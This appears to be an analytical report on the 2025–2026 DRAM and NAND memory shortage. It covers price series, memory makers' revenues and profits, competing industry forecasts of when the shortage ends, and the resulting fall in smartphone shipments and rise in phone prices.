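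Suppose that in the third quarter of 2025 a gigabit of conventional DRAM cost $1, a gigabit of HBM cost $4, and HBM made up 8% of the bits. The average price would be $1.24. If a year later conventional DRAM cost $5.00 to $5.70, HBM still cost $4, and HBM made up 9% of the bits, the average would be $4.91 to $5.55, or 4.0 to 4.5 times as much. HBM alone can therefore explain why the average price rose less than the price of conventional DRAM. Counterpoint found that HBM's share of DRAM revenue fell in the third quarter of 2026, even though HBM revenue nearly doubled.

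In the last quarter of 2025, contract prices for conventional DRAM rose by 45–50%, but the average price Samsung received for its DRAM rose by about 40%, SK Hynix's by a percentage in the mid-20s, and Micron's by only 17%. According to TrendForce, SK Hynix's average rose less because it sold more HBM, and Micron's because it had settled its prices earlier than its Korean rivals. TrendForce also reported that contract prices including HBM rose by 50–55% that quarter. This is hard to reconcile with revenue growth of 29.4% on almost flat shipments, so the makers' own averages are a better guide to what customers paid.

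The pattern was likely to reverse at the end of 2026. Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026) reports TrendForce's forecast that prices would rise 15–20% for DRAM including HBM and 10–15% for conventional DRAM alone. The probable cause is HBM4, which is new and expensive. Evertiq reports that growing HBM4 shipments had already raised Samsung's average price in the third quarter.

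### NAND, spot and retail prices

NAND contract prices rose almost as sharply as DRAM prices, but later. They rose about 60% in the first quarter of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *DRAM prices predicted to jump 63% in Q2, NAND up to 75%*. TrendForce forecast a further rise of 70–75% for the second quarter. Electronics Media's *Memory Spot Price Update* reported that the prices finally agreed were higher than expected. The combined revenue of the five largest NAND brands rose 77% that quarter, according to NewMaxx's *Combined Revenue of Top Five NAND Flash Brands Rises 77% QoQ* (2026).

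Phone storage was the scarcest kind of NAND that spring. It competes with data center drives for the same production capacity and earns the makers much less.

Choi's figures show that the average NAND price rose about another 16% in the third quarter. In November TrendForce cut its forecast for the fourth-quarter rise from 15–20% to 8–13%, as Evertiq's *NAND flash prices set to fall in 2027* (2026) reported. Together, these changes imply a NAND price 3.4 to 3.7 times that of the last quarter of 2025. Conventional DRAM prices rose 3.8 to 4.4 times over the same period.

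Other price series show smaller increases, partly because they begin at different times. The spot figures below come from TrendForce and its DRAMeXchange service. *Memory Companies Have Destroyed the Consumer Market* (Burke, Williams and Thang, 2026) gives the retail figures, which are averages that the hardware site Gamers Nexus collected from product listings.

| Product | Start | End | End price as a multiple of the start |
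|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional DRAM, contract | Q3 2025 | Q4 2026 (forecast) | 5.5–6.6 |
| 16-gigabit DDR5 chip, contract | $8.70, October 2025 | $48, September 2026 | 5.5 |
| 8-gigabit DDR4 chip, spot | $12.76, November 2025 | $42.71, November 2026 | 3.3 |
| NAND, contract | Q4 2025 | Q4 2026 (forecast) | 3.4–3.7 |
| 512-gigabit NAND on the wafer, spot | $6.46, November 2025 | $13.79, November 2026 | 2.1 |
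| 32-gigabyte DDR5 memory kit, retail | September 2025 | September 2026 | 4.6 |
| 2-terabyte NVMe solid-state drive, retail | September 2025 | September 2026 | 2.4 |

The spot comparisons understate the full rise because they start in November 2025, when prices were already climbing fast. The starting price for 512-gigabit NAND, taken from TrendForce's *Memory Spot Price Update* (2025), already included a 17.1% jump from a single week.

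Retail prices had probably not caught up with chip prices by September 2026. Burke and colleagues found that a 64-gigabyte DDR5 kit, once $240, was selling for $1,300–1,400. Such a kit normally contains 32 chips of 16 gigabits each, which would have cost about $1,540 at that month's contract price. Module makers were presumably still using chips they had bought earlier, or selling at a loss because shoppers would pay no more.

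A separate DRAM price series from the Japanese newspaper Nikkei reached a record for the tenth month in a row, at more than double its level at the end of 2025, according to Edaily's *D램값 10개월 연속 사상 최고…中업체들 "너무 비싸" 구매 보류* (2026). Some Chinese buyers had started putting off purchases because of the price.

### Why spot prices stalled while contract prices rose

By late November 2026, spot prices were falling. The spot price of an 8-gigabit DDR4 chip fell 0.95% to $42.71 on 27 November (권, 2026, *내년 메모리 시장 엇갈린 전망…낸드값 하락·D램 공급 부족*). But the contract price of the same kind of chip rose 1.8% that month to a record $28, its eighth monthly increase in a row (Ehsan, 2026, *Is the Memory Chip Boom Over?*).

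Even after the fall, the spot price was 53% above the contract price. Spot prices had risen much faster than contract prices at the start of the year, when buyers were rushing to get chips. In February a 64-gigabyte server module cost $2,200–2,500 on the spot market but only $820–950 under contract, according to GMT8 Press' *CFM releases the latest server DDR5 memory prices* (2026). Contract customers could accept another increase and still pay much less than the spot price, while spot buyers had good reason to wait.

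Spot buyers also depend heavily on consumer electronics, where demand was weak. *Memory Spot Price Update* (Read) described DRAM buyers resisting higher quotes well before prices began to fall. By mid-November, sellers were cutting prices to clear their stock, but buyers were holding out for further cuts (서, 2026, *D램·낸드 현물가격 약세…값 내려도 구매자 '관망'*). A week later, buyers were still avoiding extra inventory and trading was thin (서, 2026, *D램·낸드 현물가 동반 하락…소비자용 수요 부진*).

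DRAM spot prices fell for two days in a row after the US midterm elections, on fears that data center investment would shrink, according to 이's *DDR5 현물가격 '1% 하락', 또 'AI 고점론'…삼성·SK하이닉스 수요 위축되나* (2026). TrendForce found that companies were reviewing their 2027 and 2028 plans and that DRAM purchasing had slowed slightly, as Yicai's *机构：需求能见度低、供应链转趋保守，2028年DRAM合约价走跌风险升温* (2026) reported. But when some Chinese cloud providers cut their server DRAM orders, North American companies took the chips instead, which helped keep contract prices up.

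American demand did not support NAND in the same way. Chinese cloud providers cut their 2027 orders for data center drives by more than American providers added, according to Evertiq. NAND spot prices fell by more than 20% as distributors tried to clear their stock. That drop may have been an early sign of a fall in contract prices, which TrendForce expected to begin in early 2027.

One much-reported fall in a contract price is weaker evidence that the market is turning. A 128-gigabit NAND chip used in memory cards and USB drives rose from $2.18 in January 2025 to $30.61 in September 2026, then fell 8% to $28.20 in November, its first fall in 23 months. Ehsan blamed weak PC demand. Edaily's *낸드값 23개월 만에 꺾였다…D램 상승폭도 둔화* (2026) gave an explanation that is more convincing for a chip of this kind, which is that customers switched to other types of NAND because it had become so expensive and hard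 to find. At $28.20 it cost 22 cents per gigabit, about eight times the spot price per gigabit of the 512-gigabit NAND in the table. Its price had risen so far above that of other flash that the fall reveals little about demand for data center drives.

### Who gained

Memory makers sold $498 billion of DRAM in the four quarters to September 2026, according to TrendForce. If quarterly revenue had stayed at its level in the third quarter of 2025, the total would have been $166 billion. Customers therefore paid about $330 billion extra, and only a small part of that was for additional memory.

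| DRAM revenue, $ billion | Q3 2025 | Q4 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | 13.5 | 19.3 | 37.3 | 61.0 | 72.8 | 5.4 times |
| SK Hynix | 13.8 | 17.2 | 28.0 | 38.6 | 55.3 | 4.0 times |
| Micron | 10.7 | 12.0 | 21.8 | 36.0 | 39.8 | 3.7 times |
| Nanya | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 4.2 | 6.7 times |
| Whole industry | 41.4 | 53.6 | 97.0 | 154.7 | 192.6 | 4.7 times |

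Samsung gained the most in dollars. It overtook SK Hynix as the largest DRAM maker at the end of 2025 and stayed ahead. SK Hynix grew fastest of the three leaders in the third quarter of 2026, when it sharply raised prices for its cloud customers. Micron grew slowest over the year, partly because it had negotiated prices early, which left it with lower prices in late 2025. Nanya, which sells older DDR4 and DDR3 chips, had a larger percentage gain than any of the three. CXMT of China nearly doubled its revenue in one quarter, from $7.3 billion to $14.6 billion, according to Evertiq.

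Profits grew much faster than revenue. Counterpoint put the average DRAM price in the third quarter of 2026 at $1.90 per gigabit, which implies about 42 cents a year earlier if revenue per bit rose 4.5-fold. If each gigabit had cost 25 cents to make in both years, the maker's profit per gigabit would have risen almost tenfold, from 17 cents to $1.65.

Nanya's operating margin, the share of revenue left after operating costs, rose from 6% to 39.1% in the last quarter of 2025. Its average price rose by roughly 37% that quarter, which would have raised the margin to about 31% if the cost per bit had stayed the same. The rest of the gain probably came from spreading fixed costs over more chips and from moving production to the more profitable DDR4.

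Samsung made a record company-wide operating profit of 107.4 trillion won (about $80 billion) in the third quarter of 2026, according to TechRadar. Its mobile and network division made a loss, so the profit came from its other businesses, memory above all. SK Hynix and Micron also reported record profits.

Shareholders who bought at the peak did badly despite those profits. On 2 December 2026 Micron's shares were about 41% below their record close of 25 June, and SanDisk's were about 69% below theirs, according to Ehsan. Investors evidently no longer expected profits to grow so quickly. Micron was still worth about $817 billion.

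### Whether the makers held back supply

Burke and colleagues accused the memory makers of suppressing the market's usual boom-and-bust cycle by committing more of their output to fewer customers for longer periods. They argued that buyers of ordinary PCs were paying for this.

There is some evidence that memory makers restricted supply to particular markets. In March 2026, TrendForce reported that NAND makers were limiting shipments of PC drives to keep prices up and maximize profits. In July, it cited "disciplined production cuts" by the leading makers as one reason older consumer DRAM would keep getting more expensive.

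These practices hurt consumers, but they don't prove price-fixing, which requires an agreement between competitors. A maker acting alone would also move wafers from memory for televisions and cheap PCs to memory for servers if server customers paid more. The makers' inventories were at historic lows in the second quarter of 2026, so they were not creating the shortage by hoarding finished chips. In late 2025, Samsung's average price rose more than twice as fast as Micron's. This is weak evidence against an agreement, since the companies sell different mixes of products, but it is consistent with three makers negotiating separately in a market where buyers had few alternatives.

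## The warnings of February 2026 and forecasts of when the shortage ends

At the end of November 2026, TrendForce expected DRAM contract prices to level off in the second half of 2027 and fall from the start of 2028. Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, had given about the same date ten months earlier, in one of a series of warnings from the electronics industry. Apple, ASUS and Tesla spoke mainly about their own products, while Tan and Pua Khein-Seng, who runs the Taiwanese storage company Phison, also predicted how long the shortage would last. Their predictions were two years apart.

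### Intel: no relief until 2028

Intel CEO Lip-Bu Tan told Cisco's AI summit on 3 February, "There's no relief as far as I know." Bass (2026), in *Intel CEO says no memory shortage relief until 2028*, reported that Tan had asked two of the main memory companies, which told him, "There's no relief until 2028." Tan expected Nvidia's new Rubin accelerators and their successors to "suck up a lot of memory."

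He was well placed to ask. Cisco's *Silicon & AI*, the web page for his session, lists more than two decades in the chip industry, including 12 years running the design software company Cadence. But he got his date from companies that benefit when customers expect a long shortage, because worried customers are more willing to sign multi-year contracts at high prices.

A long shortage was against Tan's own interest, because Intel is the largest maker of PC processors and a PC brand that can't get memory has no use for a processor. Intel's finance chief, David Zinsner, warned that scarce and expensive memory could limit the company's revenue in 2026, above all in PCs, according to IDC's *The Role of Silicon, Enabling Technologies, and Networking in AI-Ready Infrastructure* (2026). The shortage did give Intel an outside explanation for weak sales, which was a reason to stress how bad it was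 in 2026 but hardly a reason to predict that it would last until 2028.

Tan's prediction was about memory in general, and it has held up well so far for DRAM. In TrendForce's main forecast, contract prices for every kind of DRAM start falling in the first quarter of 2028, according to すまほん!!'s *メモリ価格高騰、2027年後半以降終了か？* (2026). Tan looks too pessimistic about NAND, because TrendForce expects a surplus and falling prices in 2027.

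### Phison: closures, prepayment and a shortage to 2030

Phison makes controllers, the chips that manage the flash in a solid-state drive. It also makes complete drives that other companies sell under their own brands. Pua gave an hour-long interview in Chinese to a Taiwanese television show, and the video is dated 13 February. Many headlines abroad were based on a machine-translated summary that one user had posted on X. PC Gamer's *Many consumer electronics manufacturers 'will go bankrupt or exit product lines'* quoted the summary but warned that it could not confirm Pua's exact words.

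Pua's remarks about closures were probably milder than the headlines. Evertiq's *Phison warns* relays a version, which The Verge had partly confirmed through sources, in which companies that couldn't secure enough memory might have to cut back or drop product lines, or at worst shut down. The interviewer apparently raised the subject of closures, and Pua agreed. However, *Phison CEO warns of manufacturer deaths and a long crisis*, from the German technology site heise, reports that he expects various small manufacturers to collapse as early as 2026. Heise had a native speaker check its translations.

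His reasoning was that suppliers now wanted cash up front. A small drive maker used to be able to buy flash, solder it onto drives and sell them before paying for the flash. Suppose a company uses $10 million of flash a month and waits three months for its own customers to pay. The supplier used to finance those three months, but now the company needs $30 million of its own, or $90 million if flash triples in price. A company that can't raise the money may fail even if it has plenty of orders.

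It is less clear how much prepayment the makers demanded. According to the X summary, they asked for three years' worth, and the video's title also mentions three years of cash in advance. Heise reported that customers had to pay in advance, "sometimes with three-year framework agreements," which could mean paying ahead for each delivery under a three-year contract, a far lighter burden. Some form of advance payment did spread during the year. *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会* (董, 2026) reports that by October, SK Hynix had agreements with 14 major customers that usually ran for five years and included deposits.

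Pua's most precise forecast was for phones, and a later forecast by the research firm IDC falls within its range. Pua expected 200–250 million fewer phones a year, which heise put at 15–20% of world production. By November, IDC expected shipments to fall by 16.7% in 2026, according to Herbst (2026), in *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad*. That would be about 210–220 million phones, given the market of 1.25–1.33 billion that Pua's and heise's figures imply.

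It is still unclear whether many companies closed. The best-documented withdrawal is Micron's exit from its consumer brand, Crucial, to free supply for larger customers, but Micron announced that in December 2025, two months before the interview. Big phone brands have raised prices and made fewer devices. Small manufacturers can fail without much press coverage, so the lack of a visible wave of bankruptcies is only weak evidence against Pua's warning. Still, little evidence so far supports the headlines that predicted such a wave by the end of 2026.

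Sources disagree about where his date of 2030 came from. Heise attributed it to Phison's internal forecasts, while the X summary attributed it to the memory makers and added that the shortage could last another ten years. The date also looks least plausible for NAND, the chip Phison depends on. 金融界's *TrendForce预测2027年DRAM产值1.15万亿美元 合约价涨幅逐季放缓* (2026) reported TrendForce's forecast that NAND contract prices would stay flat or fall by up to 5% in the first quarter of 2027, then decline from the second quarter on.

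Pua has not changed his mind. In June he saw no end to the NAND shortage and had orders booked into the second quarter of 2027 (Han, 2026, *Phison says NAND shortage has no end in sight*). In November he predicted that AI demand would surge again after the Lunar New Year in early February 2027 and tighten NAND supply. By then Phison had secured more than 70% of the flash it wanted for 2027 (Han, 2026, *Phison locks in 70% of its 2027 NAND supply*). Either Pua or TrendForce will probably turn out to be wrong by the summer.

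Phison gains when flash prices rise after it buys the chips and before it sells the drives, and warnings of scarcity encourage its customers to order early. It has also secured so much supply for 2027 that it could lose a lot if prices fall, unless its contracts lower the price it pays too.

### Qualcomm and SMIC: fewer phones, and perhaps too many data centers

When Qualcomm, which sells processors to phone makers, reported its quarterly results in early February, its chief executive, Cristiano Amon, warned that both the short supply and the high price of memory, above all DRAM, would hold back phone makers for the next few quarters. Amon could see the shortage in Qualcomm's own orders, because phone brands that expect to build fewer phones order fewer processors. Like Tan, he lost business to the shortage and could use it to explain a poor outlook.

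IDC's forecast for phone shipments supports what he said. By late November, price seemed to be the tighter of the two constraints he had named, because phone and PC brands could absorb little more of the increases.

SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, makes many of the other chips that go into phones and appliances, so it loses orders when its customers can't find memory. In February its management warned about this problem and about the risk that companies were building too many data centers. If cloud providers are buying memory for data centers they won't fill, the shortage will last until they stop building, and a glut will follow.

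It is not yet clear whether SMIC's second warning will come true. Spending hasn't slowed. The consulting firm Deloitte expected the largest cloud and AI companies to invest more than $1 trillion in 2026, over twice what they had planned in January, and SK Hynix told investors in October that cloud providers' investment would grow by more than 60% in 2027. But some buyers had become more careful. According to すまほん!!, the Chinese cloud providers that cut their 2027 orders for data center drives feared they wouldn't get enough GPUs, which is a different problem from having built data centers that nobody wants to use.

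The Bank of Korea has estimated that South Korea's exports could fall as much as $100 billion short of earlier forecasts if large American technology companies curbed their spending (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*).

### When prices stop rising

Forecasts of the end of the shortage range from the middle of 2027 to 2030 and beyond. They differ in large part because forecasters are predicting different events. Prices can stop rising while memory is still scarce, because buyers cannot pay more. Supply can catch up with demand while prices are still several times their 2025 level. Even after prices have then fallen for a year or more, memory can still be expensive.

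The earliest dates in the forecasts are for prices leveling off. Counterpoint expected smaller price increases through the first quarter of 2027 and stable prices from about mid-2027, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). In Seoul on 18 November, TrendForce presented similar forecasts for conventional DRAM.

| Quarter | TrendForce's forecast of 18 November |
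|---|---|
| Q4 2026 | +10–15% |
| Q1 2027 | +5–10% |
| Q2 2027 | +3–8% |
| Q3 2027 | 0–5% |
| Q4 2027 | 0–5% |

The quarterly forecasts for 2027 compound to a price rise of 8–31% over the year. A week later, TrendForce lowered its outlook and said prices might be flat in the second half. If its figures for the first half still stand, prices would rise 8–19% over the year, and large buyers would end 2027 paying about six to eight times as much for conventional DRAM as in the third quarter of 2025.

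TrendForce also expected DRAM revenue to grow by 69% in 2027, to $1.15 trillion. That is compatible with such a modest rise in prices because memory was much cheaper at the start of 2026. The forecast implies revenue of about $680 billion in 2026. The first three quarters brought in $444 billion, which leaves about $236 billion for the fourth. Four quarters at that level would total $944 billion, so revenue in 2027 needs to be only 22% above the fourth-quarter pace.

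For HBM4, TrendForce forecast a wide range of $3 to $5.50 per gigabit in 2027.

TrendForce revised its forecasts substantially over the year, both up and down. In May, TrendForce's *Agentic AI Drives Structural Expansion in Memory Demand* (2026) raised the forecast for the whole memory market in 2027 from $842.7 billion to more than $1.28 trillion. The November forecasts for DRAM and NAND add up to $1.57 trillion, which TrendForce described as cuts because it had forecast an even higher figure in between. By November, TrendForce expected a bigger market than it had in May. It also expected prices to peak earlier than it had at the end of July, when it still forecast that DRAM prices would keep climbing through 2027.

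TrendForce was slow to see the rise in prices and may also be slow to see a fall, which is a reason to take its pessimistic case seriously.

### When prices fall

TrendForce's main case for a fall in contract prices in 2028 is that supply will catch up with demand. It expects the supply of DRAM bits to grow strongly from 2026 through 2028, because makers are adding capacity and moving to newer processes, and it predicts that server shipments will grow more slowly in 2028.

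In the pessimistic case, this happens sooner. Server makers lower their expectations and buy less memory, and companies across the supply chain start using up their stocks. Growth in server shipments slows as early as 2027, and conventional DRAM prices begin to fall in the fourth quarter of that year, then fall more steeply in 2028.

Several events in the autumn of 2026 made this more plausible. Worries followed the US midterm elections, and companies faced a possible change in how Nvidia helps finance neoclouds, the smaller companies that rent out AI computing power. The US Commerce Department had also restricted the supply of advanced AI chips to data centers that provide large amounts of computing to Chinese firms. TrendForce published two cases because it did not yet know how much each of these would reduce demand.

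GF Securities expected the DRAM price to halve, from a peak of $16 per gigabyte in 2027 to $8 in 2028, according to TechRadar's *Memory prices could start to fall in 2028*. The article's most hopeful scenario is a 75% drop, to what some call pre-AI pricing. Counterpoint's figures imply an average of about $3.40 per gigabyte in the third quarter of 2025, so at $8 DRAM would still cost more than twice as much as before the shortage. Even after a 75% drop, it would cost about a fifth more. The comparison is rough because Counterpoint's average includes HBM, while GF Securities forecast the price of memory modules.

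Memory prices fell by about 70% in nine months during the last slump, in 2022 and 2023. If conventional DRAM peaks at six to eight times its 2025 price, a fall that steep would still leave it at roughly twice the 2025 price.

### When supply meets demand

The forecasts that put the end of the shortage furthest away come mostly from people who were asked about supply. Gerry Chen, who runs the Taiwanese module maker Team Group, told investors on 2 November that the worst would last until the end of June 2027. He saw "no downward price trend whatsoever" that year and did not expect supply and demand to balance before the second half of 2028. In July, Wallace Kou of Silicon Motion, which makes controllers for solid-state drives, had also said that the second half of 2028 was the earliest the shortage might begin to ease, according to Han (2026), in *Memory shortage to worsen in 2027 as AI inference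 strains supply*.

Analysts disagree on whether 2027 will be better or worse than 2026. The Beijing consultancy Sigmaintell expected the gap between supply and demand to narrow significantly in 2027 as DRAM capacity grows, with a possible market pullback in 2029 (Chiang, 2026). Goldman Sachs thought 2027 might be the tightest year for DRAM supply in fifteen years, according to Yicai, but was cautious about 2028 and sharply cut its price targets for Samsung and SK Hynix shares.

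TrendForce tracks NAND supply with a sufficiency ratio, the percentage by which supply exceeds demand. By July, it had forecast that the ratio would turn positive in 2027, as DRAMeXchange noted. That month, the head of ADATA, another module maker, warned that the DRAM shortage could last ten more years, according to TechSpot's *NAND shortages could finally ease in 2027* (2026).

In mid-2026, Deloitte predicted that new supply would arrive in 2029 or 2030, and that tight supply and high prices might last until then if cloud providers kept buying. That seems late for the first new chips. Herbst reported that Willy Shih expects new factories to reach volume production in late 2027 or 2028, and existing factories can raise their output by moving to newer processes. Deloitte estimates that it takes three to five years to build a memory factory and bring it up to scale, so 2029 or 2030 may be a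 fair estimate for the new sites to reach full production.

Of the large makers, SK Hynix forecast the longest shortage. On 28 October its management told investors that demand would exceed supply until 2030, as the chairman of its parent, SK Group, had also said. The company cited the growing difficulty of the newest processes and the time it takes to build a factory. It argued that more investment would not bring a matching increase in chips, because HBM uses more resources and finer processes now add fewer bits than they used to.

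It also told investors that its DRAM and HBM capacity was "effectively sold out" through 2029, counting volumes still under negotiation. Signed long-term agreements covered just over half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. The company considered the rest very likely to become orders because it came from customers' specific purchasing plans, but several Chinese cloud providers had already changed theirs. Demand of more than twice what it can supply may also be inflated, because in a shortage, customers who expect to receive half of an order have good reason to ask for double.

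Morales (2026), in *Memory shortage could ease years earlier than RAM makers claim*, compared the makers' dates for the end of the shortage with TrendForce's. The two can be partly reconciled, because whether memory is short depends on its price. If a 16-gigabit DDR5 chip fell from its September 2026 price of $48 to $24 in 2028, many phone makers would still want far more memory than they could afford, and SK Hynix might still describe the market as undersupplied. But if contract prices were falling quarter after quarter, sellers would be having trouble selling their chips at the old price, and most buyers would say the shortage was over.

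In late 2026, price increases slowed while some buyers found memory harder to get. Han (2026) reported in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* that industry sources expected the leading makers' DRAM supply to shrink by 30–50% over the next two to three quarters. This probably describes the supply left for buyers without priority, since TrendForce expects total output to keep growing. Chen said that Team Group couldn't get enough memory under its contracts, so it had to buy on the spot market at 30–50% above the contract price.

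### Who profits from scarcity

The companies with the latest dates tend to be the ones earning the most from the shortage.

| Forecaster | Event | Expected date | Effect of scarcity on the forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterpoint | DRAM prices stabilize | Around mid-2027 | No direct gain; sells research |
| TrendForce | Conventional DRAM prices level off, then fall | Second half of 2027, then early 2028 | No direct gain; sells research |
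| GF Securities | DRAM price halves | 2028 | Brokerage; no direct gain |
| Intel (Tan) | "Relief" | 2028 | Loses PC processor sales |
| Team Group | DRAM and NAND supply meets demand | Second half of 2028 at the earliest | Record profit |
| Deloitte | New supply arrives | 2029–30 | No direct gain; sells advice |
| Phison | Supply meets demand | 2030 or later | Gains while flash prices rise |
| SK Hynix | Supply meets demand | 2030 | Record profit |

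In the third quarter of 2026, SK Hynix made an operating profit of 83.3 trillion won on revenue of 104.6 trillion, a margin of 80%. Team Group kept 36% of its revenue as net profit. Both companies have an interest in customers believing that waiting is pointless. That is a reason to discount SK Hynix's date for the end of the shortage, but not to ignore it, because the company knows its own order book and construction schedule better than any analyst does. TrendForce and Counterpoint sell research to both buyers and sellers of memory, and neither firm gains much from a long shortage.

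Shareholders had already begun to doubt that the shortage would last so long. In July, Wang (2026) reported in *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand* that a rally in memory stocks had stalled as investors wondered whether spending on AI data centers would end in oversupply. SK Hynix's shares jumped 10.9% on the day it named 2030 but remained just over 50% below their mid-year peak.

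## Smartphones, and Apple's costs

The memory shortage has hurt sales of the cheapest phones most. IDC forecast in December 2026 that shipments of phones under $200 would fall from 533 million in 2025 to about 180 million in 2027, according to TechSpot's *PC shipments are headed for their lowest level since 2005* (2026). Total shipments would fall by about 314 million over the same two years, so shipments of more expensive phones would grow by about 40 million. Part of that growth comes from price increases, because a phone whose price rises from $180 to $220 moves into the more expensive group. Apple, which sells mostly expensive phones, looks likely to ship about as many iPhones in 2026 as in 2025.

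### Why cheap phones suffer most

In February, Mochizuki reported that Counterpoint Research expected DRAM to reach as much as 30% of the total cost of a low-end phone's parts, up from 10% in early 2025. If a phone had $100 of parts, including $10 of DRAM, and the other parts stayed at $90, the DRAM would have to rise to about $39, nearly four times its original cost, to make up 30% of the total. The parts would then cost about $129.

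When memory prices rise, the cost of an expensive phone goes up by more dollars than that of a cheap one, because it contains more memory, but by a smaller percentage. TrendForce's *Mobile DRAM Contract Prices Continue Rising in 2Q26, Pressuring Smartphone Production* (2026) found entry-level phones settling at around 4 gigabytes of DRAM and high-end phones at 12. The table uses the same price per gigabyte for both. The retail prices and the cost of the expensive phone's other parts are made up for illustration.

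| | Cheap phone, 4 GB | Expensive phone, 12 GB |
|---|---|---|
| DRAM | $10 → $39 | $30 → $116 |
| Other parts | $90 | $470 |
| All parts | $100 → $129 (+29%) | $500 → $586 (+17%) |
| Retail price, if the maker passes on only the extra cost | $130 → $159 (+22%) | $1,000 → $1,086 (+9%) |

At the old price, the cheap phone left $30 for assembly, shipping, the retailer's cut and the maker's profit, so the maker can't absorb another $29. The expensive phone left $500, so its maker could absorb the extra $86 or pass it on to a buyer on a two-year installment plan, whose payments would rise by less than $4 a month.

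Actual costs soon exceeded Counterpoint's figure. IDC's *Smartphone Market Insights* (2026) reported in August that memory costs had risen by nearly 300% in a year and made up over 65% of the parts cost of low-end phones. The share is probably that high because it includes NAND as well as DRAM. If memory quadrupled in price, it must have been about 32% of the parts cost a year earlier, and a phone whose parts cost $100 then would now need about $195 of parts. Shipments of phones under $100 fell by almost 60% in the second quarter of 2026.

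Makers of cheap phones also had trouble getting chips at any price. Many of these phones use LPDDR4, an older kind of low-power DRAM. Counterpoint Research forecast in *2026 Smartphone Shipments to Post Worst Annual Decline on Record* (2026) that LPDDR4 supply would shrink by more than 40% over the year.

In February, IDC's Popal and Jeronimo (2026), in *Worldwide Smartphone Market to Decline 13% in 2026*, called phones under $100, a segment of 171 million phones a year, "permanently uneconomical." This is plausible for phones under $100 but less so for cheap phones in general. Suppose a phone sold for $95 before the shortage and had $75 of parts, including $25 of memory. If memory prices came down to twice their old level, roughly what GF Securities expects for DRAM in 2028, the parts would cost $100. A manufacturer would lose money selling that phone for $95 but could probably sell it for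 $125.

### Fewer phones at higher prices

The February forecast was already far below IDC's November 2025 forecast. It predicted the largest drop in phone shipments ever and a record average price of $523, up 14%. Most later forecasts were worse.

| IDC forecast | Shipments in 2026 | Average price in 2026 | Shipments in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | −12.9% | $523 | +2% |
| May 2026 | −13.9% | $550 | −1.1% |
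| August 2026 | −16.7% | $581 | about −3% |
| December 2026 | −14.0% | about $585 | −12.6% |

The May figures come from IDC's *Worldwide Smartphone Market to Decline 13.9% in 2026* (2026). The December figures come from Gangwar's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more* (2026). The two approximate entries in the table follow from other numbers in Gangwar's piece.

In December, IDC raised its forecast for 2026 by about 35 million phones and cut its forecast for 2027 by 72 million. Brands seem to have moved some production forward. IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026) reported in October that some had raised their production plans because they expected parts to get scarcer in 2027. Even the raised forecast for 2026 is about 177 million phones below the 2025 total, slightly less than the drop of 200–250 million that Phison's Pua Khein-Seng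 had predicted. The 2027 forecast implies a drop well beyond his range.

Research firms count the smartphones that makers ship to retailers and distributors. Their quarterly figures often differ, but the firms agreed that shipments were very weak in the third quarter of 2026.

| Change from a year earlier | IDC | Counterpoint | Omdia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2026 | −4.1% | −3.1% | +1% |
| Q2 2026 | −7.4% | −11% | −4% |
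| Q3 2026 | −22% | −20% | −20% |
| 2026, latest forecast | −14% | −13.9% | −12% |

IDC counted 255.3 million phones shipped in the third quarter and called the fall the steepest of any quarter on record. Counterpoint's count was the lowest in 14 years, according to Singh (2026), *Global Smartphone Shipments Hit a New Low with 20% YoY Decline*. Omdia counted 254.7 million, according to Semiconductor Today's *Smartphone shipments fall 20% year-on-year in Q3*. To match IDC's full-year forecast, makers would have to ship about 270 million phones in the fourth quarter, roughly a fifth fewer than a year earlier.

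Phone shipments collapsed well after memory prices jumped. TrendForce estimated that prices rose in the second quarter by at least 70–75% for the older type of phone DRAM and 78–83% for the newer type. By the third quarter, the rise had slowed to 8–13%, according to TrendForce's *Mobile DRAM Contract Price 3Q26* (2026). Brands had shipped extra phones early in the year, and retailers' stocks grew during the first half. Counterpoint Research's *Global Smartphone Market to Fall 14% in 2026* (2026) predicted in August that shipments would drop sharply once the phones made with cheaper memory had sold out.

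IDC expects shipments of 953 million phones in 2027, the first year below a billion since 2012. In November, Counterpoint forecast a fall of 6%, about half the fall IDC expects, according to IANS's *Global smartphone shipments projected to fall 14 pc in 2026* (2026). That would keep shipments just above a billion. Both firms expect growth in 2028, but IDC's forecast of 3.1% would bring shipments to only 982 million, according to 快科技's *14年来首次！2027年全球手机出货量跌破10亿部* (2026).

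IDC expects the average price of a smartphone to rise by half, from about $455 in 2025 to $682 in 2027. Part of that increase comes from cheap phones disappearing from the market. If a market sold one $150 phone for every $750 phone, the average price would be $450. If half of the cheap phones disappeared, the average would rise to $550 without any phone getting more expensive. IDC expects every major brand to raise its prices by 10–30% in 2027, which is a better guide for someone about to replace a phone.

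### What the phone makers did

Early in 2026, Xiaomi, Oppo and Transsion cut their shipment targets for the year, Oppo by as much as 20%, according to Chinese press reports that Mochizuki cited. Even the lower targets turned out to be too optimistic, at least for the second half. According to Omdia, third-quarter shipments fell by 39% at Oppo (including realme and OnePlus), 33% at vivo and 29% at Xiaomi.

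Oppo and vivo raised prices across their main markets. Xiaomi also raised prices and gave up cheap models to protect its margins. IDC found that brands tried to keep some phones under $200 by reissuing older models or selling 4G versions.

Phone makers can also raise prices indirectly by offering less memory and storage for the same money. iTiger's *IDC Forecasts 11.3% Drop in Global PC Shipments for 2026* includes IDC's example of a phone that used to come with 12 GB of DRAM and 256 GB of storage and now comes with 8 GB and 128 GB at the same price. TrendForce found that 16 GB phones were becoming rarer at the high end and that mid-range phones were returning to 8 GB. Brands were also asking app developers to reduce their apps' memory use.

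TrendForce still expected the average phone in 2026 to have 8.5 gigabytes of DRAM, 10% more than in 2025, because phones with 2 or 3 gigabytes were disappearing. If shipments fall by 14% and each phone has 10% more DRAM, phone makers use only about 5% less DRAM in total, which frees up little memory for other buyers.

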